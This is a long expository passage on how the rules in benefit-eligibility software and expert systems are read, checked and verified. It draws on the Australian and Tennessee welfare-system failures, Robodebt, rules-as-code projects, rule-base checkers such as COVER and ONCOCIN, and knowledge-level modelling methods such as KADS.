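Routine checks also missed the error. The department tested the code against the business rules, and the code matched them. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but it assumed that the law supported automatic cancellation. An automatic checker that searched for contradictions among the coded rules would presumably have found none, because the rules were consistent with one another.

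In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the department on a different matter noticed the error. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and nearly ten months to stop the cancellations. The 2022 Act had also required it to set up protections for people subject to automated decisions, including quality checks on the technology. More than three years later, it had not done so.

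### An exception the program did not apply

In Australia the coded rule was out of date, but a program can also contain the right rule and fail to use it. Tennessee's Medicaid agency, TennCare, found this after it introduced a new eligibility system in 2019. Medicaid provides health coverage to people in the US on low incomes. Disabled people who receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit, qualify automatically. They can lose SSI when another Social Security payment starts or goes up, so federal law has exceptions that let some of them keep Medicaid. One covers people who became disabled before age 22 and now receive payments based on a parent's work, whom officials call Disabled Adult Children. Another, the Pickle Amendment, allows for cost-of-living increases.

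Suppose a woman who has been disabled since birth receives SSI until her father retires. She then gets $1,300 a month on the strength of his work record, and cost-of-living increases raise this to $1,500. If the income limit is $900 and she has no other income, the tests give these results:

| Test | Income counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1,500 | Over the limit |
| Pickle, which leaves out increases since she lost SSI | $1,300 | Over the limit |
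| Disabled Adult Child, which leaves out her Social Security | $0 | Eligible |

A program might apply the last test with rules like these:

- Rule 1: If the person's record has a Disabled Adult Child marker, leave Social Security payments out of the income count.
- Rule 2: If the income count is within the limit, approve the person.
- Rule 3: If no rule has approved the person, end the coverage.

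A lawyer could check all three rules and find nothing wrong. But if the marker never reaches the recipient's record, Rule 1 does not match, her income count stays at $1,500, and Rule 3 ends her coverage. She would receive the same letter if a programmer had forgotten to write Rule 1. Like the rule that added a second cabinet when no slot was free, Rule 3 responds to something missing, so a fault in any earlier step can trigger it.

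In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found similar failures in TennCare's new system. For several months, the system did not consistently load the information that should have prompted a Pickle review. It also failed to properly load the markers for Disabled Adult Children and for disabled widows and widowers, so until 2020 staff had to search for them in other agencies' data, which they did not always do. When TennCare moved Michael Hill's record into the system, the system put him in the Pickle category although he was a Disabled Adult Child. As a result, it excluded too little of his income, calculated that he was over the limit, and began to end his coverage.

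Other errors had nothing to do with eligibility rules. The old system had given DiJuana Davis's family and another family the same case number, and TennCare merged their records when it transferred the data. It then sent letters to the wrong address and, when nobody answered, ended coverage for Davis and her five children, so she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

The court ruled in August 2024 that programming errors and design defects had kept TennCare from consistently considering every eligibility category, in violation of federal law. The plaintiffs did not prove all their claims. According to *Federal court*, a Tennessee Lookout news report on the ruling, TennCare failed to properly evaluate the eligibility of thousands of families. Not all of those failures came from the code.

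Even thousands of errors would be hard to see in the agency's totals. Before the pandemic, TennCare carried out about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other rechecks a month, or 3.6 million a year. If 5,000 of these went wrong, the error rate would be about 0.14%. The system was also an improvement in some ways, since it could make decisions automatically, which the old ones could not, and often approved people overnight. The errors mattered so much because they fell heavily on disabled people in rare categories, whose coverage depended on an exception.

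### What caseworkers and claimants could see

MYCIN's HOW command named the rule behind a conclusion, whereas TennCare's letters cited a 95-page compendium of regulations. The court held that citing the compendium was not a lawful explanation. The letters also misleadingly stated that TennCare had considered all the eligibility categories.

TennCare could close an appeal without a hearing unless the person raised what it called a valid factual dispute. This test would be hard to meet for someone whose facts were right but whose marker was missing. One father, Dr Gavigan, wrote that his daughter qualified as a Disabled Adult Child, and repeated this when TennCare asked for more information. He did not know that TennCare had moved her to a different category. TennCare closed the appeal because he had not raised a factual dispute. The court found that the policy denied people hearings they were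 entitled to. The policy had also cut off one of the few ways the agency could learn about faults in its program.

Appeals that got through did reveal faults, usually with a lawyer's help. Johnny Walker lost his coverage in July 2019 although he was still receiving SSI. His sister appealed by telephone, but TennCare rejected the appeal as late. He applied again, and TennCare told him he fitted no category. A legal advocacy group then wrote to TennCare's general counsel, and the agency recognised its error the next day, after eleven weeks in all. The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them.

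Caseworkers saw little more than claimants did. As late as 2023, a TennCare employee wrongly started to end Patrick Guyton's coverage because his marker was not in the "normal place" in the system. In Colorado, county staff had to go through as many as 80 screens for one moderately complex application and copy data between them by hand, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Someone working this way would find it hard to tell a faulty rule from their own typing error.

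Contractors usually write and maintain the code. Deloitte designed, built and still maintains Tennessee's system. A senior TennCare official has the final say on changes, but she presumably approves descriptions of them without reading the code. Deloitte has also programmed Colorado's system since 2018, for at least $315 million by the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). The Center, an anti-poverty advocacy group, wants the state to change the contract, which requires Colorado to pay for a minimum number of hours even if it doesn't need them.

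Colorado's case also shows how hard it is to separate faulty code from other causes of error. The state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food aid. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) describes program errors, such as using out-of-date financial information and setting the wrong deadline for a reply, as well as errors that better training or guidance for county staff might prevent. Nobody can tell from the repayment how much each kind of error contributed.

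In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly passed a law to replace the state's benefits technology with separate parts built on published standards, under the state's direction. This should make it easier to change contractors. It would help officials check eligibility rules only if the rules were kept in a separate part, in a form officials could read.

### Unreadable code and unlawful policy

Australia's framework had faults in its code as well as in its legal basis. Deloitte reviewed the program for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which has published a later version of Deloitte's statement containing the findings. The program had a rules engine, but programmers often bypassed it by writing fixes straight into the code, partly because the department had no dedicated maintenance budget. Thousands of lines had accumulated that duplicated or conflicted with others, much as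 Lehman's law of increasing complexity would predict. Nobody had kept a record linking the law to the business rules and the code, so any change meant tracing its effects by hand through several databases.

The department had reported three "IT defects", which affected at least 1,326 people in total. The first was a pair of errors that had wrongly applied demerits, suspensions and cancellations to 1,165 people since 2018. Deloitte says the errors were discovered in July 2023, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in April 2020 the department's IT staff had found an error affecting the same number of people. Programmers introduced the second defect, which affected 73 people, while repairing the first. The third put 88 people into the penalty process even though the program had removed their fifth demerit.

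Deloitte concluded that only the second was a defect in the ordinary sense. In the other two, the code did what its designers had specified in 2018, but the specification was wrong, so a programmer searching the code for bugs would not have found them. Poor code was at least partly to blame for the second, because its irregular structure made any repair risky, though Deloitte also faulted how the department had followed its own retesting procedures.

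In August 2025, a journalist questioned the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about case citations in the Deloitte report, and the department has since replaced the report with corrected versions, most recently in February 2026, as its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page records. Problems with the citations are less likely to affect the findings about the program, because those draw on a technical team's analysis of the code, which Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* describes.

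Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, was different because its central rule was simple and its designers intended it. The scheme looked for benefit overpayments by dividing a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her annual income was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she had truthfully reported nothing, and would ask her to prove otherwise or repay money.

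The rule averaged annual income over 26 fortnights, and both the rule and its flaw were easy to understand. Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which an average can't establish, and the government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not prove a debt this way. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme blamed the removal of "the human element", among other things, and referred to the suppression of concerns. Clearer code would not have stopped people who understood the policy and went ahead anyway. Publishing the formula might still have let welfare lawyers challenge it sooner.

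The 964 cancellations fall between these two situations. The coded rule was as easy to read as Robodebt's, but officials apparently did not know that it had become unlawful. They needed someone to compare it with the statute. Deloitte recorded that, in general, nobody could trace the business rules back to the legal tests they were meant to apply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since planned to have people make more of the decisions and to compensate people.

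### Testing with invented households

People who cannot see the code can still test what it does. In 2020, Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic described a way to test online screening tools, which suggest whether someone might qualify for a benefit. They invented households based on US census data and had a program enter each one into the tool. They also wrote their own program from the published eligibility guidelines. Wherever the tool and their program disagreed about a household, at least one had to be wrong. The method exposed major errors in a real screening tool and produced examples that anyone could enter to reproduce them.

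This makes checking far easier, because a reviewer only has to understand how the guidelines apply to one household on which the programs disagree, not every rule. But the method misses any mistake that both programs make. In the Australian case, a tester working from the policy guide would have expected a third failure to lead to cancellation, and the program would have passed. A tester working from the amended Act would have looked for the step at which an official decides whether to cancel, and found none. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore advises agencies to start their tests from the legislation and to repeat them after each modification.

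Tests on random households also tend to miss rare exceptions. If one household in a thousand falls under a particular exception, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of including none. Testers can avoid this by making up at least one household for every exception, and another that narrowly fails to qualify.

Even then, outside testers could not have found Tennessee's error. If a tester had typed in that an applicant was a Disabled Adult Child, the program might well have given the right answer, because the fault was in loading the marker for that status from another agency's data. Finding it would have required sending invented records through the same data feeds, which only the agency or its contractors could do.

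### Writing the law as code

Escher and Banovic had to write their own version of the rules because no government had given them one. Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to publish an official version that computers can run, ideally while they are still drafting the law. OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in France, lets people write each tax or benefit as a formula. They can cite the relevant law and record the date from which each amount or formula applies, so the program can also calculate what someone was due in an earlier year.

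In Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, programmers put each piece of code directly beneath the legal text it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can go through them together. The language is built around exceptions. In the Tennessee example, a programmer would write the general rule that all income counts and mark the rule for Disabled Adult Children as an exception to it. The exception applies wherever it appears in the file. If two exceptions apply to the same person and the programmer has not ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict, whereas OPS5 would have picked one without reporting the conflict. Denis Merigoux and the other developers of Catala reported in 2021 that translating French family benefits into it had uncovered an error in the official implementation.

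Rules as code would probably have exposed the Australian problem. Someone who tried to write "the Secretary may determine that the payment is cancelled" as a formula would have had to say where the determination came from, and would have seen that the program cannot make it and an official has to enter it. However, an author in a hurry could still write "cancel" and skip that question. A published version also does not correct the agency's own program unless the agency uses it or regularly compares results, and it cannot supply a marker that never arrived.

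Some agencies are turning to AI to handle eligibility rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one US state agency claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. How easily people could understand such a system's rules depends on whether it writes them out. If it does, lawyers can compare each rule with the statute and testers can run invented households through them, just as they could with a programmer's work. If the rules exist only inside the model, there is no text to compare with the law, and people can check the system only by testing it.

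States must now code a large new set of exceptions. A federal law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity by January 2027, with exemptions for groups such as parents of young children and people who are medically frail. Each exemption will probably depend on a marker in a data source, as in Tennessee. Upturn, in its *Comments on Medicaid administration technology*, warns that states often launch such systems with known problems or without proper testing. Upturn is an advocacy group, but the Tennessee findings fit that description.

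One way to protect people without relying on anyone to read the code is to change what happens when information is missing. Since 2020, TennCare has asked the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person has stopped receiving SSI before denying coverage on that basis. Upturn would go further and have states assume as far as possible that people are still eligible. In the invented program, Rule 3 could send anyone whom no rule had approved to a caseworker and keep their coverage in place until the caseworker decided. If this happened in 2% of the 300,000 monthly checks, caseworkers would have 6,000 cases to review each month. Some people would also stay on Medicaid longer than the law allows, and a state would have to decide how many such errors to accept to avoid cutting off someone like Michael Hill.

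## What automatic checking of rule bases finds and misses

Checking a benefit rule against the law requires someone who can read both. Other mistakes are visible in the rules alone, so a program can search for them before anyone runs the system. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) sorts these defects into four types: redundancy, conflict, circularity and deficiency (missing knowledge). The table illustrates these types and some of their special cases with pairs of rules for packing and sending parcels.

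| Defect | Two rules | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | If heavy and fragile, use a crate. If fragile and heavy, use a crate. | The rules are duplicates. |
| Subsumed | If fragile, add padding. If fragile and urgent, add padding. | The second rule adds nothing to the first. |
| Conflicting | If heavy, send by road. If urgent, send by air. | A heavy, urgent parcel gets two carriers. |
| Circular | If insured, record as valuable. If valuable, record as insured. | Neither rule can start unless somebody supplies one of the facts. |
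| Unreachable | If it contains a battery, record as "hazardus". If hazardous, send by road. | Because of the spelling mistake, the second rule never acts. |
| Missing | If small, use an envelope. If large, use a box. | Nothing covers medium parcels. |

Preece and colleagues call such cases anomalies because they are symptoms and not necessarily errors. The subsumed rule may be harmless, or its author may have meant to write "add double padding", and a person has to decide which.

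The program also needs facts about the subject. If no parcel can be both heavy and urgent, the two carrier rules never conflict, but somebody has to give the program that fact. The usual example in this literature is that no patient is both male and pregnant. Like the rules, the list of these facts is written by hand and can be incomplete.

### A table for each decision

The first published checker was part of ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe it in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*. Each rule set one value, such as a dose, and named the drugs and treatments it applied to. The checker collected all the rules that set the same value in the same context, listed every combination of the conditions those rules mentioned, and marked which rules covered each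 combination.

In one example from ONCOCIN, a system builder has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the changes caused any errors. The rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan in one treatment. The dose depends on whether the blood counts are normal, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle after significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. A default rule covers the four with normal counts. A more specific rule also covers one of those four, but the checker reports no conflict because ONCOCIN tries default rules last. In the four combinations that call for a lower dose, the checker finds one where two rules give the same dose, one where two rules give different doses, and two that no rule covers.

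Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while they were building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and duplicates, generally because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no facts were really alternative values of a single attribute. Both specialists and knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than individual rules. This favourable report comes from the people who built the tool, and it gives no counts of errors.

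They regarded only conflict as certain to be an error among the inconsistencies they looked for. Redundant rules do no harm in a system that stops at the first successful rule, until someone edits only one of the copies. In a system with certainty factors, like MYCIN, two redundant rules count the same evidence twice.

### Following chains of rules

ONCOCIN's checker compared only rules that set the same value. CHECK, which Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, compared every rule with every other. According to its developers' paper, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, it also charted which rules depended on which. But comparing rules in pairs misses problems that appear only when three rules are considered together. Suppose one rule records parcels with batteries as hazardous, another sends hazardous parcels by road, and a third sends parcels with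 batteries by road. The first two rules together make the third redundant, though it duplicates neither. Someone may have written the third rule as a deliberate shortcut, but anyone who changes the policy on hazardous parcels has to find it and change it as well.

KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, handled chains of rules by working forward from the facts that a user supplies. For each conclusion, it computed every minimal set of those facts that leads to it. If "send by road" follows from "contains a battery" in two ways, one of the rules is unnecessary. If "send by air" also follows from "urgent", and nobody has declared that urgent parcels never contain batteries, the program reports a potential contradiction. Ignoring the conditions about having no carrier yet, this check would find the conflict over urgent parcels with batteries in the shop's first rules, whatever order they were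 in.

Checking can take a lot of computation. KB-Reducer took ten hours to check a base of 570 rules and generated 35,000 sets of facts. Looking for missing rules takes even more, because the checker must consider combinations that nobody has written rules for. One system of 144 rules used 49 items of data with three possible values each, and ONCOCIN's method would have had to list 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

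COVER, which Preece's group built at Concordia University in Montreal, used two shortcuts and generated about 11,000 combinations for the same system. It started with the smallest combinations, and once it found one that no rule covered, it skipped all the larger ones that contained it, which loses nothing. It also combined only items that the existing rules already connected, so it can miss the kind of rule that nobody has thought of. If no rule in the shop connects weight with destination, COVER will not report that heavy parcels to islands may need one.

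### What COVER found in finished systems

Preece's group tried COVER on systems that other people had built and tested. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies in four of them. The rates in the last column are calculated from his figures.

| System | Purpose | Size (rules or similar items) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency | Anomalies per 100 items |
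|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults, for NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care, for the UK health service | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults, for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The largest of the four systems had the lowest rate. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, suggest that the form of the rules matters, though four systems are too few to settle the question. DISPLAN was the only one that made much use of variables, which let one rule cover many cases but also give its author more ways to make mistakes.

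Preece and Shinghal checked which of these anomalies revealed errors. They report that anomalies frequently did, even though all the systems had passed their developers' tests and been released to users. One NASA rule could never fire because it required the attitude-hold system to be off and the gyro to be on, a combination that somebody had declared impossible. The rule should have required the attitude-hold system to be on.

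A conflict in DISPLAN was harder to see. One rule recorded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another marked every category of home assessment as irrelevant for homeless patients. Both rules were sensible, but "going home" was one of those categories, so the program could conclude both "no" and "irrelevant" for it. To notice the conflict, a reader would have had to know what was on the list of categories, which neither rule stated.

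Three kinds of anomaly were often false alarms:

- Subsumed pairs, where the author relied on the engine to try the more specific rule first.
- Loops that the designers had intended.
- Missing rules for situations in which the right thing to do was nothing.

DMS1 had an example of the first. One rule applied when four warning lamps were lit, and another when three of the same four were. The engine tried rules in the order they were written, and the four-lamp rule came first, so the program gave the right advice. Preece and Shinghal argue that this still made the system needlessly hard to understand, because part of the three-lamp rule's meaning was hidden in its position. Adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to that rule would have fixed the problem, but it would have made such rules longer, and the system stayed as it was.

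COVER also raised a false alarm of the last kind in DMS1, reporting a missing rule for the case in which a fuse had not blown and the user had replaced it. Preece's later table shows no deficiencies for DMS1, so deficiencies were apparently counted differently in the two accounts.

The fastest checks turned out to be the most useful. Searching for conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that nothing uses takes time roughly proportional to the number of rules, and the problems it finds are usually real errors. Tracing every chain of rules can in theory take exponential time, but it was feasible in these systems because the chains were short.

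### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers plant known faults and count how many are found, because the errors a checker finds in finished systems do not show how many it missed. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reviews three such experiments.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota introduced faults at different stages of developing a system of 41 rules. A simple checker that compared pairs of rules found between 19% and 38% of the faults, depending on the stage. Test cases that people had written from the system's requirements found between 62% and 92%. But the system was small enough to test exhaustively, unlike large ones.

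A study for the US nuclear industry compared people looking for faults with and without an automatic checking tool. Those with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. But the groups using an enhanced version of COVER still found only 59% of the faults. The study did not compare the tools with running test cases.

The third experiment is the most informative because it combined methods on a realistic system. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, took a 207-rule program that monitored satellite batteries and had different people plant about 25 plausible faults in each of three copies. The faults included typing errors, wrong numbers, missing conditions and deleted rules. The researchers then ran a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a program that generated test cases.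 Together, the three methods revealed at least 61% of the faults in every copy, but none could be relied on to reveal much more than a third on its own. Fewer than 29% of the faults found were revealed by more than one method, so the researchers would have missed many faults if they had left out any one method.

Up to about ten out of 25 faults therefore escaped all three. The researchers also had an easier task than a maintainer would, because they had the original, working version and used it to dismiss false alarms and to tell whether a test result was right.

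### Questions that no checker can always answer

All of these checkers make assumptions about the engine. COVER and KB-Reducer assume that rules only add conclusions and never withdraw them, and COVER also assumes that there are no certainty factors. The first assumption excludes OPS5 programs like XCON, whose rules change and delete facts, and the second excludes MYCIN, which uses certainty factors. A checker can still produce useful warnings about such systems, but its results don't guarantee what will happen in a run.

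No automatic checker can decide, for every rule base, whether a run will ever stop. Davis and King point out that rules can reproduce any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program and input.

If rules can imitate any program, no checker can always tell whether their order matters. Suppose a rule base imitates a program and has two more rules that wait until the imitation has finished. If there is no answer yet, one sets it to 1 and the other sets it to 2. The order of these two rules matters exactly when the program stops, so a checker that could always tell whether order matters could also tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

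If the rules use only a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, a checker can in principle give exact answers by trying every combination. But 30 such facts have about a billion combinations, and each additional fact doubles the number.

Some automatic tests can return "don't know". Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein developed tests of this kind in the 1990s for active databases, which run rules automatically when the data changes. Their test for termination draws an arrow from one rule to another if the first can set off the second. If the arrows form no loop, every run must end. If they do, the result is "don't know", because the run may or may not end. For example, a rule that splits any box of more than 20 items into two halves can set itself off, but it always stops because the boxes keep getting smaller. A person has to show this, because the test can't.

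Preece and colleagues think circular rules cause no trouble in most systems like OPS5, because refraction stops the engine from applying a rule to the same facts twice. That can be true when the rules only conclude things already in memory, but not when they create new facts, as in the cabinet program that never stopped adding cabinets.

The other property, confluence, means that every order of acting leads to the same final result. It holds if every run ends and every two rules commute, meaning that it makes no difference which acts first. Suppose a shop has one rule that takes £10 off for members and another that takes 20% off in a sale. A member buying something for £100 in the sale pays £72 if the £10 comes off first and £70 if the 20% does. The test would report this pair, and the shop could then decide which rule should have priority. Priorities complicate the test, because a third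 rule with a higher priority may act between the two. The test is also conservative, so two rules that change the same price will fail it even if no customer could qualify for both.

### Do larger rule sets contain more errors?

The best-known evidence comes from firewalls, which use a list of rules to decide what traffic may enter or leave a computer network. Avishai Wool surveyed the rule sets of company firewalls in 2004, and again with a larger sample in 2010, looking for well-known mistakes such as letting in risky kinds of traffic. Both times, many firewalls were badly configured, and more complex rule sets tended to contain more mistakes.

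This evidence, from rules much simpler than XCON's, supports the view that people find rules harder to understand as they accumulate. But a longer list also has more places to make a mistake. The surveys do not show that each rule in a large set was more likely to be wrong, and of the four systems that COVER checked, the largest had the fewest anomalies for its size.

### Consistent rules that are wrong

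Software engineers distinguish verification from validation, which Preece, quoting Barry Boehm, describes as "building the system right" and "building the right system". A checker does verification. It compares rules with one another and with any declared constraints, so it can't detect a mistake that the rules share. If a shop's weight limit is 20 kilograms but every rule uses 30, the rules are consistent. Australia's coded benefit rules were also consistent with one another after the law had changed.

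A checker can't fill the gaps it finds. For each dose that ONCOCIN's rules failed to cover, the checker printed the missing rule in English, with all its conditions and a blank where the dose should be. The cancer specialist had to supply the dose, and the next check would not have detected a wrong one.

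## Describing knowledge separately from the rules

ONCOCIN's checker could print a missing rule because all the rules it compared did the same job, setting one value for one combination of conditions. The rules in MYCIN and XCON did many different jobs, and the if-then form did not record which job each rule did. In the 1980s, several research groups tried to solve this by describing what a system knows and how it reasons before anyone wrote a rule. Rules were then one possible way to program that description.

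### The knowledge level

In his 1980 presidential address, the first to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Allen Newell supplied the theory for describing knowledge separately from the rules. A questionnaire on how to represent knowledge had just drawn about 80 replies from researchers, and he found no consensus in them on any substantive question. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, attributed part of the confusion to people mixing up knowledge with the data structures that hold it.

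Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. Circuits carry voltages, logic units process bits, and programs process symbols. A programmer can work without knowing anything about the circuits. Newell proposed a further level above the program, where a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. The agent follows one law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

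The cabinet program has a short description at this level. Its knowledge is that every component needs a slot and that a model-X disk should have a spare slot if one is left over. Its goals are a complete order and no unnecessary cabinets. Anyone can work out from this that the customer needs one cabinet, without knowing about time tags or LEX. The program puts two in the order, so its rules do not meet this description. Newell regarded knowledge as a specification of what a program's symbols should be able to do, and on that view the fault is in the rules.

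But the description can't replace the rules. If putting the disk in slot A and putting it in slot B both lead to the goal, the principle allows either, so the reader can't tell which will happen. Newell also called the knowledge level an approximation and did not guarantee how much of a system's behaviour it would cover.

### One pattern in many programs

Newell's agent has no internal structure, so his description leaves out the steps of reasoning. William Clancey looked for terms to describe those steps too. Clancey (1985), in *Heuristic Classification*, analysed ten rule-based systems, including MYCIN and PUFF, along with the book-recommending program GRUNDY, which used frames, and SOPHIE III, an electronics program written directly in Lisp. He found the same pattern in all of them, which MYCIN illustrates:

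1. Abstract the data. If an adult's white blood count is below 2,500, it is low, and a patient with such a problem may be a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection.
2. Match the abstraction to a class of solutions. Compromised hosts tend to get gram-negative infections.
3. Refine the class. One gram-negative infection is an *E. coli* infection, and more specific evidence may point to it.

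Clancey called this heuristic classification. The uncertain, experience-based knowledge is mainly in the second step. The abstractions are mostly definitions, comparisons with a normal value, or generalizations to a broader category, such as classifying a judge as an educated person. Programs usually treat them as certain.

The pattern helps a reader by dividing a chain of rules into steps. The reader can check rules in the first step as definitions and keep medical arguments for rules in the second. The pattern also shows what a program cannot do, because heuristic classification only selects from a list of solutions written in advance. It doesn't suit a program like XCON, which had to construct each configuration.

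At least five of the twelve programs were MYCIN or programs built with its engine, so their shared origin may explain some of the similarity. GRUNDY and SOPHIE III are better evidence that the pattern does not depend on rules. Clancey also warned that naming the method did not mean recommending it. He listed better explanation and teaching programs among the model's potential benefits that had not yet been achieved.

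### Building systems around a method

B. Chandrasekaran's group at Ohio State University treated such patterns as building blocks, which it called generic tasks. Each is defined by its input and output, the forms of knowledge it needs, and the way it uses that knowledge. *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems* gives the example of hierarchical classification, which takes a description of a situation and finds the most specific category that fits it. The knowledge consists of a hierarchy of categories and ways to judge how well the data match each one. The program checks whether a category fits and, if it does, considers its subcategories. The group wrote a language specifically for this task, called CSRL.

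It also had a planning language, DSPL. Baumann (1986), in *Expert Systems Workshop*, describes a demonstration in which a DSPL program chose aircraft and weapons for a mission. The program explicitly included the order in which planners consider things, whereas a reader of MYCIN had to infer such an order from how the conditions were arranged.

John McDermott, who had built R1, took a related approach called role-limiting methods. The designer fixes a method in advance, and the method limits the roles that any piece of knowledge can play. SALT, which he developed with Sandra Marcus, used a method called propose-and-revise. It proposes a value for each part of a design, checks the constraints, and applies a known fix if a constraint fails. An expert therefore supplies only constraints, fixes, and ways to calculate values. Because SALT collected each entry for a particular role, a maintainer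 knows what each entry does, whereas a rule in R1 could do any of many jobs.

*Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999), a review of research on keeping knowledge bases up to date, reports that SALT generated 2,130 of 3,062 rules from what experts entered. SALT could also answer "why not" and "what if" questions, for example by finding which value had blocked an expected result. However, developers could not easily adapt it to a problem that needed another method.

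### A boiler in three layers

KADS, a European research project that began in the 1980s, and its successor CommonKADS offered a more general way to write such descriptions. The CommonKADS model of expertise has three layers. The domain layer contains facts about the subject. The inference layer describes the basic steps of reasoning and the roles that facts play in them. The task layer specifies the order of the steps.

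Suppose a heating company wants a program that diagnoses boilers that have stopped heating. As flat rules, it might be:

- Rule 1: If the pressure is below 0.5 bar and there is a damp patch, report a leak.
- Rule 2: If the pressure is below 0.5 bar and somebody has just bled the radiators, report that the system needs refilling.
- Rule 3: If the pressure is at least 0.5 bar, the burner is out and the cooker has no gas, report a gas supply fault.
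- Rule 4: If the pressure is at least 0.5 bar, the burner is out and there is no spark, report a faulty igniter.

The same knowledge in three layers looks like this:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Domain | Pressure below 0.5 bar is low. Leaks and bleeding the radiators cause low pressure. Low pressure, gas supply faults and faulty igniters put the burner out. Each fault has a sign, such as a damp patch for a leak. |
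| Inference | *Abstract* turns a reading into a finding. *Select* sets aside any finding that another finding explains. *Hypothesise* goes from a finding to its possible causes. *Test* looks for the sign of each cause. |
| Task | Abstract all the readings, select a finding, hypothesise its causes, test each one, and report those that pass. |

Given a gauge reading of 0.3 bar, a burner that is out and a damp patch, the program abstracts two findings, low pressure and the burner being out. It sets the second aside because low pressure explains it. It then hypothesises a leak or recent bleeding, tests both, and reports the leak, which is also the answer Rule 1 gives.

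Separating the knowledge from the rules improves readability most. In Rules 3 and 4, the condition that the pressure is at least 0.5 bar might mean that gas faults never occur at low pressure, or it might be there to control the order of diagnosis. The condition about age in MYCIN's rule on alcoholic patients has a similarly unstated purpose. The domain layer contains the actual reason, that low pressure puts the burner out, and a heating engineer can check it without knowing how the program runs. But the layers do not guarantee that the reason is recorded, because a modeller in a hurry could have written "check the pressure first" in the task layer and left the reason out.

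The layered version is also safer to change because the limit appears only once. Suppose the manufacturer raises the limit to 0.8 bar, and a maintainer of the unlayered version edits Rules 1 and 2 but overlooks the others. A boiler at 0.6 bar has shut itself down, so there is no spark, and Rule 4 reports a faulty igniter. The customer then pays to replace a part that works.

Tracing is easier if the program records its steps by name, since "hypothesised a leak" is more informative than "Rule 1 acted". Prediction improves less. A reader no longer has to work out the order of steps from the engine's policy, because it is written down, but still has to find every cause of a finding and every sign of each cause. That is easy with four faults, but with thousands of domain facts the search would be much like the one needed to predict an answer from Cyc.

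The layers can also narrow the search for a mistake. Frank van Harmelen and Manfred Aben analysed a simple method that abstracts data and then hypothesises causes, and Menzies lists the three ways it can fail to reach a diagnosis. The domain layer may have no abstraction for the reading, have no cause for the finding, or have both but name the finding differently in each, such as "low pressure" in one and "pressure loss" in the other. A maintainer who knows the method can check these in turn.

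### What the comparisons measured

In a series of exercises called Sisyphus, research teams compared their modelling methods by applying them to the same problem. The first problem was to allocate members of a research group to offices, and the second was to design lifts, which SALT had already been used for. The exercises showed that several methods could handle the same problem, and they showed how the resulting models differed. They could not show much about how easy the models would be to understand over time, because the teams started from a written problem description and did not have to maintain their systems for years afterwards.

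The third exercise, on classifying rocks, supplied material from several experts, which is closer to what knowledge engineers face. *Extending the SISYPHUS III Experiment from a Knowledge Engineering Task*, by Richards and Menzies, compares seven knowledge bases built from this material. Experts may use different words for the same concept or the same word for different concepts, and each problem needs a different remedy. Richards and Menzies report that their procedure for resolving such differences halved the initial conflict. They did not measure how well the systems classified rocks, because nobody had defined precise standards for doing so. Experts who agree can still be wrong, so the reduction in conflict does not show that the combined knowledge base was better.

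The tools SPARK, BURN and FIREFIGHTER interviewed users about their business, matched their answers to 13 reusable mechanisms, and generated a program. According to Menzies, development across nine applications took 1 to 17 days with the tools and 63 to 250 days without them. These figures cover building the systems, not changing them later.

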